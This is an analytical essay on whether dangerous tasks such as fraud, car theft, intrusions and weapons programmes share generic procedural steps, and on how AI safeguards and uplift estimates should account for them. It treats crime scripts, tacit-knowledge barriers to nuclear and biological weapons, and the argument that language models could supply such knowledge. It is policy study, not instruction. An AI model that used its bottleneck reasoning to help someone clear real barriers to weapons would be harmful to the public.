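# Procedural knowledge common to many dangerous tasks, and how safety policy should treat it

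## What is procedural knowledge, and when is a step generic?

Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, as opposed to knowledge that something is the case. People use it to cook, drive and run businesses, and also to do harm. Someone who sets out to make a weapon, run a fraud or break into a network needs some facts that are useful only for that purpose. They also have to get materials, work at a larger scale, escape notice and find out why something failed, all of which people also do for legitimate reasons. Whether these ordinary kinds of work form a core of skills reusable across harmful tasks is an unsettled question in AI safety. The answer affects whether safeguards, laws and other controls should target that core, and how much legitimate work they would damage if they did.

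This question matters in practice for language models, because a model that refuses to give a recipe may still help with the rest of the work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, after its tests showed that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. A safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers, sent flagged questions to a less capable model. The block caught many everyday questions about health and schoolwork, so in August 2026 Anthropic redrew the boundary, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. The boundary still covers only biology, though, and much of the work in any biological project, lawful or not, isn't biology.

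As a harmless example, suppose a home brewer decides to open a commercial brewery. She has to find regular suppliers of malt and hops, and to scale up from a pot on the stove to a tank that fills a room. When a batch turns sour, she has to find out why. She also wants to keep her best recipe from her competitors.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The modern discussion starts with the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) argued against the idea that an action is intelligent only when prior thinking guides it. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises and can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently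 too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is more than knowing any number of facts.

If our brewer gave a rival her whole notebook, the result would be much the same. Ryle still thought such notes had some use. The recipes of Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer, describe how good cooks cook, and they help people who are still learning. He called such rules "banisters for toddlers". This matters for safety policy because it is often concerned with novices and half-trained people, whom written rules help most.

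Most philosophers accepted this view for decades. Then in 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing one (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* covers the debate at length). On their account, knowing how to swim is knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a learner can watch a swimmer, be told truly that she could swim that way, and believe it, yet still drown if she tried. Defenders reply that she knows the fact only by observation and not in a practical way, but critics find this notion of a "practical way" obscure. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already execute.

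This dispute matters less for dangerous knowledge than one might expect, since neither side thinks the learner can swim. Pavese's comparison is probably the most useful part of it. If it is right, a reader can gain an ability from instructions only if they can already carry out each of the smallest operations, so a page of brewing notes would help a pastry chef a lot but do little for someone who has never cooked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records Ryle's later point that know-how comes in degrees, so a person can partly know how to brew and then improve. A safeguard that treats a capability as something a person either has or lacks is therefore a simplification.

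### What people know but cannot write down

Part of know-how seems hard or impossible to write down. It is usually called tacit knowledge, and people mostly learn it by practice or from one another. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, even if her theory of it is wrong. Recognising a face is similar. British police at the time had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks but learn to recognise a disease at the bedside.

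Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. The teacher's words always leave a gap, he said, and the pupil who closes it has discovered something the teacher could not say.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, thinks that the term "tacit knowledge" conflates three different things. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realize that others need to be told. An older brewer may never mention that one supplier's malt varies from sack to sack, because it seems too obvious to her. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle or the feel of the mash against a paddle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. Examples include how to ride through a particular city's traffic and how cloudy a beer may be before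 customers send it back. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine could do much of the baker's work, but it couldn't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book in which Collins developed the scheme, shows how far this departs from Polanyi, who had treated tacit knowledge as personal. Collective tacit knowledge is located in society, and individuals depend on society for it.

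These kinds differ in how fully they could be written down. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can yet see how to do so for collective knowledge. All three feel the same to a learner, since each takes time with someone who already has the knowledge, and most real skills mix them. So when an expert insists that nobody can learn a technique from a book, there may be a fundamental obstacle to writing it down, or it may just be that nobody has done so yet.

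AI has begun to help with at least the shallower obstacles. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, written exchanges in which novice and expert tutors responded to children's mistakes in mathematics. The model wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to be following. The team then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, between 85 and 99 in each group after exclusions, and had them respond to similar mistakes. Those who trained with the model's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those who trained with expert tutors' own guidance. GPT-4o also helped score the answers, which limits the result, although the team checked its ratings against those of experienced tutors. The experiment gives good reason to think that a model can recover what experts forget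 to say. But tutoring by text is done entirely in words, so the result gives no reason to think that a model can teach the physical feel of a skill such as paddling.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical paper, goes further and argues that models can themselves acquire tacit knowledge. It uses the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of the term, meaning rules that a system represents only implicitly but that causally affect its behaviour. Collins would object to applying the word "knowledge" to any machine, because machines do not share our social life. Assessing misuse does not require settling this disagreement, because the harm depends on what a person manages to do with a model's help.

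### The operation and its object

A step in any task consists of an operation, such as buying, scaling, hiding or repairing, and the object on which someone performs it. Finding out why a batch of beer turned sour and finding out why a program crashed are the same operation on different objects. Ryle noticed something similar in logic, where students learn to see a common form in arguments about different subjects.

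A step's purpose is separate from its operation and its object, and can't be inferred from either. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. The model should explain how, but should refuse if the user adds that the knife is for killing his sister, even though the operation (whittling) and the object (the knife) are the same in both requests.

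Four operations come up most often as candidates for the shared core, the supposed set of steps that most dangerous tasks have in common:

- *Acquisition* is getting materials, equipment or services. The brewer does it when she signs a contract for malt.
- *Scaling* is making a process that works in small amounts work in large ones, as she must when she leaves the kitchen.
- *Avoiding detection* is keeping others from learning what one is doing. Her version is guarding the recipe.
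- *Debugging* is finding out why something failed, which in her case is the sour batch.

Avoiding detection fits least well. Hiding a recipe from a competitor and hiding a crime from the police are both concealment, but skill at lawful concealment may not make anyone much better at the criminal kind.

### Two measures of how generic a step is

Calling a step "generic" can mean that many different tasks need it, or that hardly anyone who uses it means harm. It helps to give each its own measure. The breadth of a step is the number of different tasks it serves. Its harmful share is the number of harmful uses divided by the number of all uses. A clearly generic step has great breadth and a small harmful share. Specific knowledge, which serves one dangerous end or very few and has little other use, has small breadth and a large harmful share. These are the familiar cases, and they tempt people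 to treat the measures as one. They can come apart in both directions:

| | Small harmful share | Large harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| **Serves many tasks** | Finding out why a process failed | Laundering money, which fraudsters, traffickers and extortionists all need |
| **Serves few tasks** | Judging when one particular style of beer is ready | The recipe for a nerve agent |

Money laundering is broad and almost always harmful, so a control on it reaches many crimes and, if it identifies laundering accurately, burdens honest people comparatively little. The beer-maker's judgement is narrow and harmless. The number of tasks that share a step therefore does not show how much restricting it would burden honest people. It also does not show how many of those tasks are dangerous, since a step might serve hundreds of lawful trades and a single crime.

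Both measures also depend on how finely one describes the step. "Buying things" serves nearly every human project, "buying laboratory equipment" serves fewer, and one can narrow the description until it fits a single purchase. Philosophers call this the generality problem: any particular act belongs to many types, wide and narrow, and nothing about the act determines which type is the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is also a problem for theories of know-how. A shared core may therefore appear partly because someone described the steps broadly. A sensible safeguard is to settle the description before counting anything, at the level where a real control would operate, such as a kind of sale or a kind of request.

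The harmful share leaves out how bad the harm is. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, proposed a measure that puts it in:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

When the ratio is above 1, the misuses do more harm than the legitimate uses do good. Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses. If the average misuse does 5,000 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good, the ratio is 5, even though almost everyone involved is innocent. Anthropic reasons in a similar way when it asks its models to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders intend harm, because they could do so little damage.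 The ratio is hard to estimate because the harm term is usually a guess, and for rare catastrophes it outweighs every other term.

### Dual-use and uplift

"Dual-use" means usable for both legitimate and harmful ends. It is a weaker term than "generic", since it implies nothing about how many tasks use a step and very little about what share of those uses are harmful. Growing a pathogen to make a live vaccine is dual-use but highly specialised. Anthropic also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. That work is dual-use too, though few tasks call for it.

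Uplift is how much better a person does with a given aid than with what was already available. If 30 of 50 home brewers with access to a model made a sound commercial batch, and 20 of 50 did so with only books and the internet, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the conflicting ways organisations use the word. RAND, a research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another. Anthropic sets a demanding baseline when it refers to capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else.

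The choice of baseline matters a lot for generic steps because ordinary help with them is easy to find. The brewer can ask the firm that sold her the tank, hire a consultant or call another brewer, so even excellent advice from a model may give her little uplift. Someone with a crime to hide cannot ask around as freely, so the same advice could give them more uplift, and an average taken over honest volunteers might miss this difference.

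### A strong and a weak form of the hypothesis

The shared-core hypothesis has a weak and a strong form, and people often present arguments for one as if they supported the other. The weak form is that most dangerous tasks share a core of acquisition, scaling, avoiding detection and debugging. The strong form is that this core makes harm possible. On this view, people who know the core need only a little specific knowledge to switch from one dangerous task to another, and a recipe is not enough for people who don't.

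The weak form could be true but useless for policy. Most crimes involve reading and travelling, and nobody proposes to restrict those. Crime scripts, which are criminologists' step-by-step breakdowns of offences, can show that steps recur. The strong form needs evidence about bottlenecks, the steps at which most attempts fail. Historians have looked for this kind of evidence in their work on tacit knowledge as a barrier to weapons programmes. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a design for a novel toxin is a problem only if somebody can also produce and distribute the toxin. This is a good reason to think a recipe is not enough, but it does not show that the missing part is the same across dangerous tasks.

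The strong form also requires skill to carry over from one object to another, and the older literature gives some reason to doubt that it does. Polanyi remarked that identifying an insect resembles diagnosing a disease, yet the taxonomist and the doctor each have to learn by practicing under a teacher, and expertise with insects takes many years. They share the operation but little of the skill. Our brewer's talent for tracing the cause of a sour batch might help her a little in a bakery and hardly at all in a garage. A language model could weaken this objection, because a single model is trained on text about beer, bread and engines, and its user doesn't need to transfer the skill. People could then reuse the core through the model even if very few could reuse it on their own.

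## Do different dangerous tasks share the same steps?

A language model can help people reuse a core of skills only if such a core exists. The weak form of the hypothesis is that most dangerous tasks share certain steps. Criminology can help test this, because its researchers have been breaking offences down into steps for three decades. However, they did so to prevent particular crimes and seldom to compare crimes with each other, so their results need to be interpreted carefully.

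### Crime as a script

The method comes from Derek Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). Cornish worked on situational crime prevention, which tries to make offences harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of reforming offenders. Designing such measures requires knowing how offenders carry out a crime, but for many crimes researchers knew only parts of the process, such as how offenders pick a target. Cornish wanted a way to document the whole process, from the first preparations to the aftermath.

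The idea of a script comes from cognitive science. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson were working out how a computer might understand stories, and they proposed that people store their knowledge of routine events as scripts. Their favourite example was the restaurant, where the customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. A script also has roles, props and locations, and its early scenes make the later ones possible.

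Cornish also drew on the psychologist John Anderson's account of how factual knowledge becomes skill. The learner begins with facts, which practice turns into many small procedures, each good for one step. Procedures that regularly occur together then merge into larger ones. By this stage, the person acts quickly and may no longer recall the original facts. A written script only lists the steps, so two crimes with identical scripts could still require quite different kinds of practice. Cornish offered the script as a metaphor and did not claim that it describes a mechanism in the offender's head.

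### From a subway mugging to any activity at all

Scripts can be more or less general. The restaurant script covers several "tracks", such as the fast-food restaurant and the cafeteria, which differ in detail. Cornish used five levels, from most specific to most general: the track, script, protoscript, metascript and universal script. The table shows two of his examples next to a lawful one that follows the same pattern.

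| Level | Robbery | Car theft | Eating out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metascript** | Theft of property | Theft of property | Buying a service |
| **Protoscript** | Robbery | Car theft | Buying a meal |
| **Script** | Robbery from a person | Taking a car for temporary use | Eating in a restaurant |
| **Track** | Subway mugging | Performance driving | Fast food |

The universal script applies to all three columns, with the same stages in each. For car theft, *Understand the crime from beginning to end*, a Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guide for crime analysts, gives a simplified list of Cornish's joyriding stages: preparation, entering the setting, enabling conditions, selecting the target, completing the theft, exiting the setting and aftermath.

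These stages would turn up in most other crimes too, because the top level of the scheme was designed to be general. Cornish took the universal script from work by Leddo and Abelson, who had suggested that the scenes of any script can be abstracted into general ones with the same function. They also had ordinary activities in mind, and the same stages would fit a visit to the dentist.

The middle levels are more informative. Another of Cornish's examples is stealing cars for resale. Its stages are theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. Joyriding also counts as car theft at the protoscript level, but the two diverge once the thief has the car, because a joyrider doesn't need to sell it.

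### Why Cornish distrusted general scripts

Although Cornish's scheme includes very general levels, he advised readers to work mostly at the specific ones. He thought prevention depends on detail, so analysts should begin with a single instance of a single crime and generalise only as similar cases come in. For example, they need to know whether a thief wants a car for a joyride or for export, because a measure that stops one kind of theft might do little about the other. He included the levels mainly to warn against "premature abstraction". People who group crimes by one or two features, often without studying actual cases, risk treating activities as alike when they differ in important ways.

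He did not rule out general measures. He expected that, once researchers knew more, some might work across crimes that share a particular scene, such as stealing a car or breaking into premises. But when a measure against one crime had also reduced others, this was usually a lucky side effect, and he doubted that anyone could plan for it. His examples of shared scenes are concrete, and "breaking into premises" is much narrower than "acquisition" or "avoiding detection".

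Criminologists who have tried to apply the universal script complain that deciding which abstract stage an action belongs to can take more work than analysing the action itself, and may not be worth the effort. Some have cut the stages to four (preparation, pre-activity, activity and post-activity), which makes the script easier to use but helps them find fewer points at which to intervene.

Cornish's paper suggests in reply that analysts who start from a general template notice what is missing, because they have to ask about every stage, including the ones offenders don't mention. Police, for instance, had paid more attention to how thieves disguise stolen cars, which helps with detection, than to information that might prevent the thefts.

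This seems a good defence of the template as a checklist, but it also means the template can't serve as evidence for a shared core. If an analyst's form has a box for preparation, the analyst will find something to put in it whatever the crime, and the completed forms will appear to show that all crimes have the same stages.

### What comparisons across crimes have found

Better evidence comes from researchers who compared scripts of different crimes to find what they had in common. Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023) did this for online fraud in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*. In late 2021 they searched five academic databases for work published since 2008 and, with a few additions from reference lists, collected 3,251 records. Removing duplicates and screening the rest left 17 studies, and they added two more recent ones. The 19 studies cover phishing,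 romance scams, investment fraud, trade in stolen data and several other crimes.

Leclerc and Morgenthaler found three recurring elements, though none was universal even within fraud. In most forms of fraud, offenders communicate with the victim. In most scripts, they recruit "enablers", people outside the main group who make the crime possible, such as programmers or bank employees. In several types of fraud, they use money mules, whose bank accounts receive stolen money and pass it on.

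The way the review selected crimes partly guaranteed this result. It included only crimes that had an online element and involved a financial transaction, and such crimes will tend to include some means of reaching people and some means of moving money. The studies also overlap, since one phishing study extends two others. On the other hand, many of the 19 described only a few stages of the crime, so some elements may be more common than they appear. On balance, the review is decent evidence that online frauds resemble each other, but it provides no evidence about whether they resemble other dangerous tasks.

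The three elements also match the proposed core only loosely. Recruiting enablers is a kind of acquisition, with services in place of materials, and money mules help offenders avoid detection. But communicating with a victim is not one of the four operations, and scaling and debugging are not among the three elements. The absence of debugging from crime scripts is weak evidence that it doesn't matter to fraudsters. Researchers build the scripts from court documents, police reports, interviews and online forums, and a tidy sequence of steps tends to leave out failures and repairs. The evidence will stay weak until more researchers also collect failed and abandoned attempts, as Cornish urged.

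Even a single type of fraud can be carried out in different ways. Leclerc and Morgenthaler reproduce a phishing script by two Dutch researchers, Loggen and Leukfeldt, which has ten numbered steps and two variants. The variants share six steps, and the rest depend on how the offenders get at the money. The shared steps include forming a group and spending the proceeds, which hardly anyone would consider dangerous knowledge.

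Shared steps are hard to count even in larger collections of crime scripts, because researchers use different categories and terms. Dehghanniri and Borrion (2021), in *Crime scripting*, reviewed over 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018. *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* (2024) examines scripts for cybercrime and reports that few researchers keep Cornish's nine categories. Most use far fewer, and some use only three. Some researchers divide "stages" into "phases", while others divide "phases" into "stages". An analyst also learns very little from comparing the "tools" in different scripts when the word can mean a web browser or a set of account credentials.

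For these reasons, *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* concludes that findings from a script probably apply only to the crime it describes. A count of shared steps across the existing literature would reflect, to an unknown extent, how researchers prefer to label things. Researchers also still study one crime at a time, much as Cornish recommended. For example, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) devote the review and script analysis in *Love as Bait* to romance scams.

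### Shared suppliers and shared skills

Another kind of overlap depends less on labels. Cornish observed that many crimes in an area rely on the same services, such as receiving stolen goods, laundering money, supplying documents and premises, and finding accomplices. He expected different offences to intersect at these points.

This is probably the best support in his paper for the idea that crimes have something in common. In a complex crime, different people often perform different scenes. A car thief who sells through a dealer in stolen goods has to know the dealer but not the dealer's trade, and a fraudster can hire a programmer without learning to program. The crimes share a set of suppliers, and this could be true even if no individual had any know-how that carried over from one crime to another. The difference between shared suppliers and shared know-how matters for deciding whether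 to control services or knowledge.

Skills do sometimes carry over. Cornish mentions offenders who knew how to use the telephone system covertly and without paying, and who took up computer hacking in the 1980s. People often reached distant computers by telephone then, so the old skill was directly useful. But this is a fairly specific skill moving to a neighbouring offence, and it doesn't show that someone who is good at avoiding detection in one field will be good at it in a distant one. The example is consistent with Polanyi's remark that the taxonomist and the doctor each have to train separately.

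### Weapons programmes and computer intrusions

Weapons programmes are much more dangerous than fraud or car theft, and accounts of them commonly name research and design, getting materials and equipment, production, testing, and delivery as steps. For computer intrusions, the standard reference is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its two main levels are "tactics" and "techniques". A tactic is a goal of the attacker, such as learning about the target, getting into a network, moving around inside it, collecting data or causing damage. A technique is a way of achieving that goal.

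Some of the categories match. ATT&CK has a tactic for building up resources, which corresponds to acquisition, and both lists end with an effect on a target. The middle stages differ more. Production, which includes scaling, takes up much of a weapons programme but has no real counterpart among the tactics, because copying software takes almost no effort. The weapons list has no counterpart to moving from one computer to the next. ATT&CK lists concealment as a separate goal, while the usual stages of a weapons programme leave it out, although a secret programme needs it throughout. Neither list has a heading for debugging, though testing comes close.

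These differences may reflect who wrote the lists as much as the work they describe. MITRE writes for defenders who watch networks, so it catalogues what they can see there. Analysts of weapons programmes look for facilities and materials. A list written for a different purpose might make the two activities look more similar or less similar.

MITRE has also pooled security organisations' reports of techniques they observed in actual attacks. A small set of techniques accounts for most of these sightings, so attackers with different targets and motives keep doing many of the same things. This is stronger evidence of reuse than any match between the names of stages, because techniques are described in finer detail. However, the pool contains only what the contributors' tools can detect, so well-hidden techniques will be under-represented. The attackers also all face similar computers running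 similar software, which gives them a reason to act alike that, say, an intruder and a forger wouldn't have.

### The missing control

None of these comparisons includes lawful projects, and without them it's hard to know what an overlap means. Suppose two frauds have six of their ten steps in common. This looks like a core of fraud, until someone checks an honest mail-order company and finds that it has five of the ten in common with each of them. The quantity of interest is the difference:

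Excess overlap = (average share of steps common to two dangerous tasks) − (average share of steps common to a dangerous task and a comparable lawful one)

In this invented example, the excess is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If it were zero, dangerous tasks would still have a shared core, but that core would be common to organised human activity in general rather than specific to harm. The result depends on which lawful tasks are used for comparison. A mail-order company is a fair match for an online fraud, and a vaccine factory might be one for a biological weapons programme. Leclerc and Morgenthaler's review doesn't provide the data for the second term because it covers crimes rather than lawful tasks, as do collections of crime scripts generally.

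An informal version of the test is still possible. All seven joyriding stages also fit the brewer from the previous section's trip to an auction to buy a second-hand tank. She brings money and a van, enters the hall, waits for the right lot, chooses a sound tank over the dented ones, buys it, drives away, and puts it to use.

The stages can also describe events that nobody intended. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing presents Cornish's scripts alongside William Haddon's division of road accidents into pre-crash, crash and post-crash stages, and a similar scheme for how crowds assemble and disperse. *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* first illustrates its diagrams with a company that receives an order, accepts or rejects it, and then ships the goods while making sure of payment. The paper later uses the same notation for a phishing script. At this level of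 description, the excess overlap must be close to zero.

The three common elements of online fraud are slightly better evidence of excess overlap. Two have obvious lawful counterparts, since sellers communicate with their customers and most companies hire outsiders for work they can't do themselves. The third, using a money mule, depends on the wording. Estate agents and payment companies do it every day if it means "having someone else receive a payment and pass it on", but there are far fewer lawful cases if it means "using someone else's account to hide who ends up with the money". So some excess overlap remains, but only when the description includes the purpose of the step, which an outsider often can't see.

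Cornish gives a reason to expect the excess there. A restaurant is set up to help customers through the script, whereas crimes take place in hostile surroundings and often involve people who are unwilling or unaware that they are taking part. The main purpose of a criminal script is therefore to deal with obstacles, and experienced offenders have alternatives ready for many of the things that could go wrong.

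Avoiding detection fitted least well among the generic steps, because skill at lawful concealment may not help much with criminal concealment. For the same reason, it is the most likely of the four to be more common in dangerous tasks than in lawful ones. Debugging looks like a poor candidate by comparison, as do acquisition and scaling, which ordinary manufacturers do routinely.

Even so, the excess could be smaller than it looks, because undercover police officers, investigative reporters and security testers hired to break into companies' networks also have to avoid being noticed by people who would stop them. It also isn't clear that hiding involves the same steps in different dangerous tasks. Hiding a payment from a bank, an intrusion from a network monitor and a factory from inspectors are different problems, with different opponents and different ways to fail. To settle this, a researcher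 would have to compare what people do in each case at a level of detail that few would publish, for good reason.

### How overlap changes with the level of description

The trade in disguised cars shows how quickly overlap can fall as the steps are described in more detail. The crime has five scenes, and Cornish points out that with just two ways of performing each, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes through it. All 32 share the same five scenes, so any two overlap completely at that level. But two routes chosen at random use the same methods in half the scenes on average, and in all five only once in 32 times. With ten decision points and three options at each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, and two random ones agree at about a third of the points.

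Cornish expected offenders to settle on a few tried and tested combinations rather than choose at random, which would raise the overlap again. The concentration in MITRE's sightings suggests that computer attackers do something similar. This is a reason to study what people actually do, because lists of stages and possible routes don't show how often people reuse the same combinations.

The variation described so far is within one kind of crime. The overlap between different kinds depends heavily on how generally their steps are described. At the most general level, all dangerous tasks share the stages of preparation, action and aftermath, but so do lawful activities such as running an auction or a brewery. The next level down contains the four operations of the supposed core. Most elaborate projects involve acquiring things and fixing what goes wrong, although many crimes, such as a single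 mugging, involve no scaling. Lawful projects involve all of these operations too. At the level of the individual track, a subway mugging and a nerve agent programme have essentially nothing in common.

Steps such as laundering money, breaking into premises or getting a foothold in a network fall in between. The evidence points to several clusters of these steps, each shared by a family of dangerous tasks. Crimes for profit share the step of moving money because they all have proceeds to move. Someone who builds a weapon to kill people may have no proceeds to launder, and a weapons programme has production problems that a romance scammer doesn't face. Computer intrusions form a third family and have many steps in common. Some tasks belong to more than one family. Ransomware attackers, for example, have to get into a network and then collect a payment.

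The weak form of the hypothesis is thus true if the steps are described broadly enough, but then it is also true of nearly everything else people do. It is doubtful for specific kinds of sale or request, which are what a real control would have to target. The local clusters are a more modest but probably more useful finding. A control on money laundering can reach many crimes for profit at once, but there is no reason to expect it to reach a lone poisoner who isn't trying to make money.

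## Which steps stop people who try?

Everyone who opens a brewery has to buy malt, but hardly anyone fails at it. Some of the steps that dangerous tasks share could also stop very few people. The strong form of the hypothesis is true only if the shared steps are bottlenecks.

### A chain of steps

A simple model shows how much a single step can matter. Suppose a task has n steps, the person has to succeed at all of them, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at another. If p1 is the chance of success at the first step, p2 at the second and so on, the chance of completing the task is:

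P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Suppose a task has six steps and a person has a 0.5 chance of completing each one. Their chance of completing the whole task is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Help that increases the chance to 0.8 on two steps would bring the overall chance to 4%, about two and a half times as high, but the person would still fail 96 times in 100. If one step instead has a 0.01 chance, even perfect help with the other five would bring the overall chance to only 1%.

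If a step has probability p of success, perfect help with it multiplies the chance of completing the whole task by 1/p. That is a factor of 100 when p is 0.01, 2 when p is 0.5, and only about 1.1 when p is 0.9. Help with an easy step therefore adds little to the chance of completing any one task, however many tasks share the step, and refusing that help reduces the chance only slightly. Much of the debate about weapons is over which steps have a low probability of success.

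### What slowed the weapons states

One long-standing answer is that the hard part is tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that it is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They reasoned that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

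Mackenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from attempts to copy the atomic bomb. Their newspaper article about the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb in June 1945. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it were excellent physicists and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with scientists who had worked on it, and took longer still.

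A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the four years, because the Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013) describes a cleaner case. In 1952 the United States decided to open a second weapons laboratory, whose designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first. Their first two tests failed. They were trying new designs and materials, so this case isn't perfect either, but it's hard to blame the failures on a lack of documents or money.

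Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme rather than stopping it. A programme without it fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer. What counts as tacit also changes. One method of copying DNA, now routine, depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory until manufacturers built much of the skill into a machine. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that nothing they found rules out people building a crude nuclear device fairly quickly if they are prepared to take short cuts.

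*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that expertise and information did not guarantee success in past biological weapons programmes. The outcome also depended on how leaders organised the work, managed people and let them share knowledge. Secrecy made all of this harder, since people in a covert programme can't talk freely.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a weapon that a Soviet institute designed and sent to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. She reports that the plant received extensive protocols and samples but still took five years. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and skills then took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the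 original. This is better evidence than the Soviet copy of the atomic bomb because the plant belonged to the same state and had the designers' cooperation.

She also stresses integration, the work of making the stages fit together. Each stage needs different skills, and a mistake in one can ruin the product of the stage before, as dirty bottles would ruin our brewer's good brew. Both the American and the Soviet programmes at times faced contamination that they could not overcome.

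These cases all concern states that wanted weapons fit for an army. In a discussion of the book that grew out of this work (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), the political scientist Jacques Hymans objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. A leak from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town, yet she dates the start of large-scale testing of the weapon to the late 1980s. Hymans infers that it may be easier to make something that kills many people than something an army can aim and control. If so, the barriers that frustrated armies are a poor guide to those a terrorist would face, although Hymans also dismissed the lone terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction in the basement as "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

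### A rich group that struggled

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo comes closer to the threat that worries AI developers. It spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, according to an estimate cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI. Drawing on a study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, Righetti notes that the cult failed several times to make biological weapons before giving up and making a chemical one. It used that weapon to kill people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

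According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, as Eden and colleagues relate it, the cult had the usual faults of secret programmes, but worse. Such programmes choose people for loyalty over competence, fear distorts their decisions, and they organise work to avoid detection rather than to learn. The cult also lacked state support.

This supports the view that organisation matters, but it is also some evidence against the idea of a single reusable core. The same leaders, money and secrecy lay behind the cult's biological and chemical efforts, but only the chemical effort produced a weapon it could use to kill. What the group had learned about buying things and staying hidden was not enough for biology. One group is a small sample, though, and its chemical effort might also have gone badly with slightly worse luck.

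### The case against the tacit-knowledge barrier

If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a language model that works only with text should be fairly safe. Some researchers had doubts about the barrier before such models were common. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, thought that discussions of weapons programmes often neglected tacit knowledge, but also that information technology had partly eroded it as a barrier.

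Brent and McKelvey (2025) go much further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND. They argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011 without scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, a commentary from early 2026, describes how he learned from the internet, obtained what he needed, made the parts and put them together. He also had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong. According to the commentary, Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory operations used with animal viruses.

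From this case and from past efforts to write down laboratory procedures, they derive "elements of success", which include acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures. They argue that models can put these elements into words. To test this, they discussed a demanding laboratory task with a virus with three models from 2024, and judged the models' guidance accurate. If they are right, the supposed barrier is largely made up of things nobody had bothered to explain.

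The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can sometimes succeed alone. It doesn't show how often, because people who gave up seldom leave a record. If a hundred people each had the 1.6% chance from the chain above, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of them succeeded. So a success can happen even when the steps stop nearly everyone who tries. The conversations with models have a different weakness, because two well-informed authors judged the instructions and no novice carried them out.

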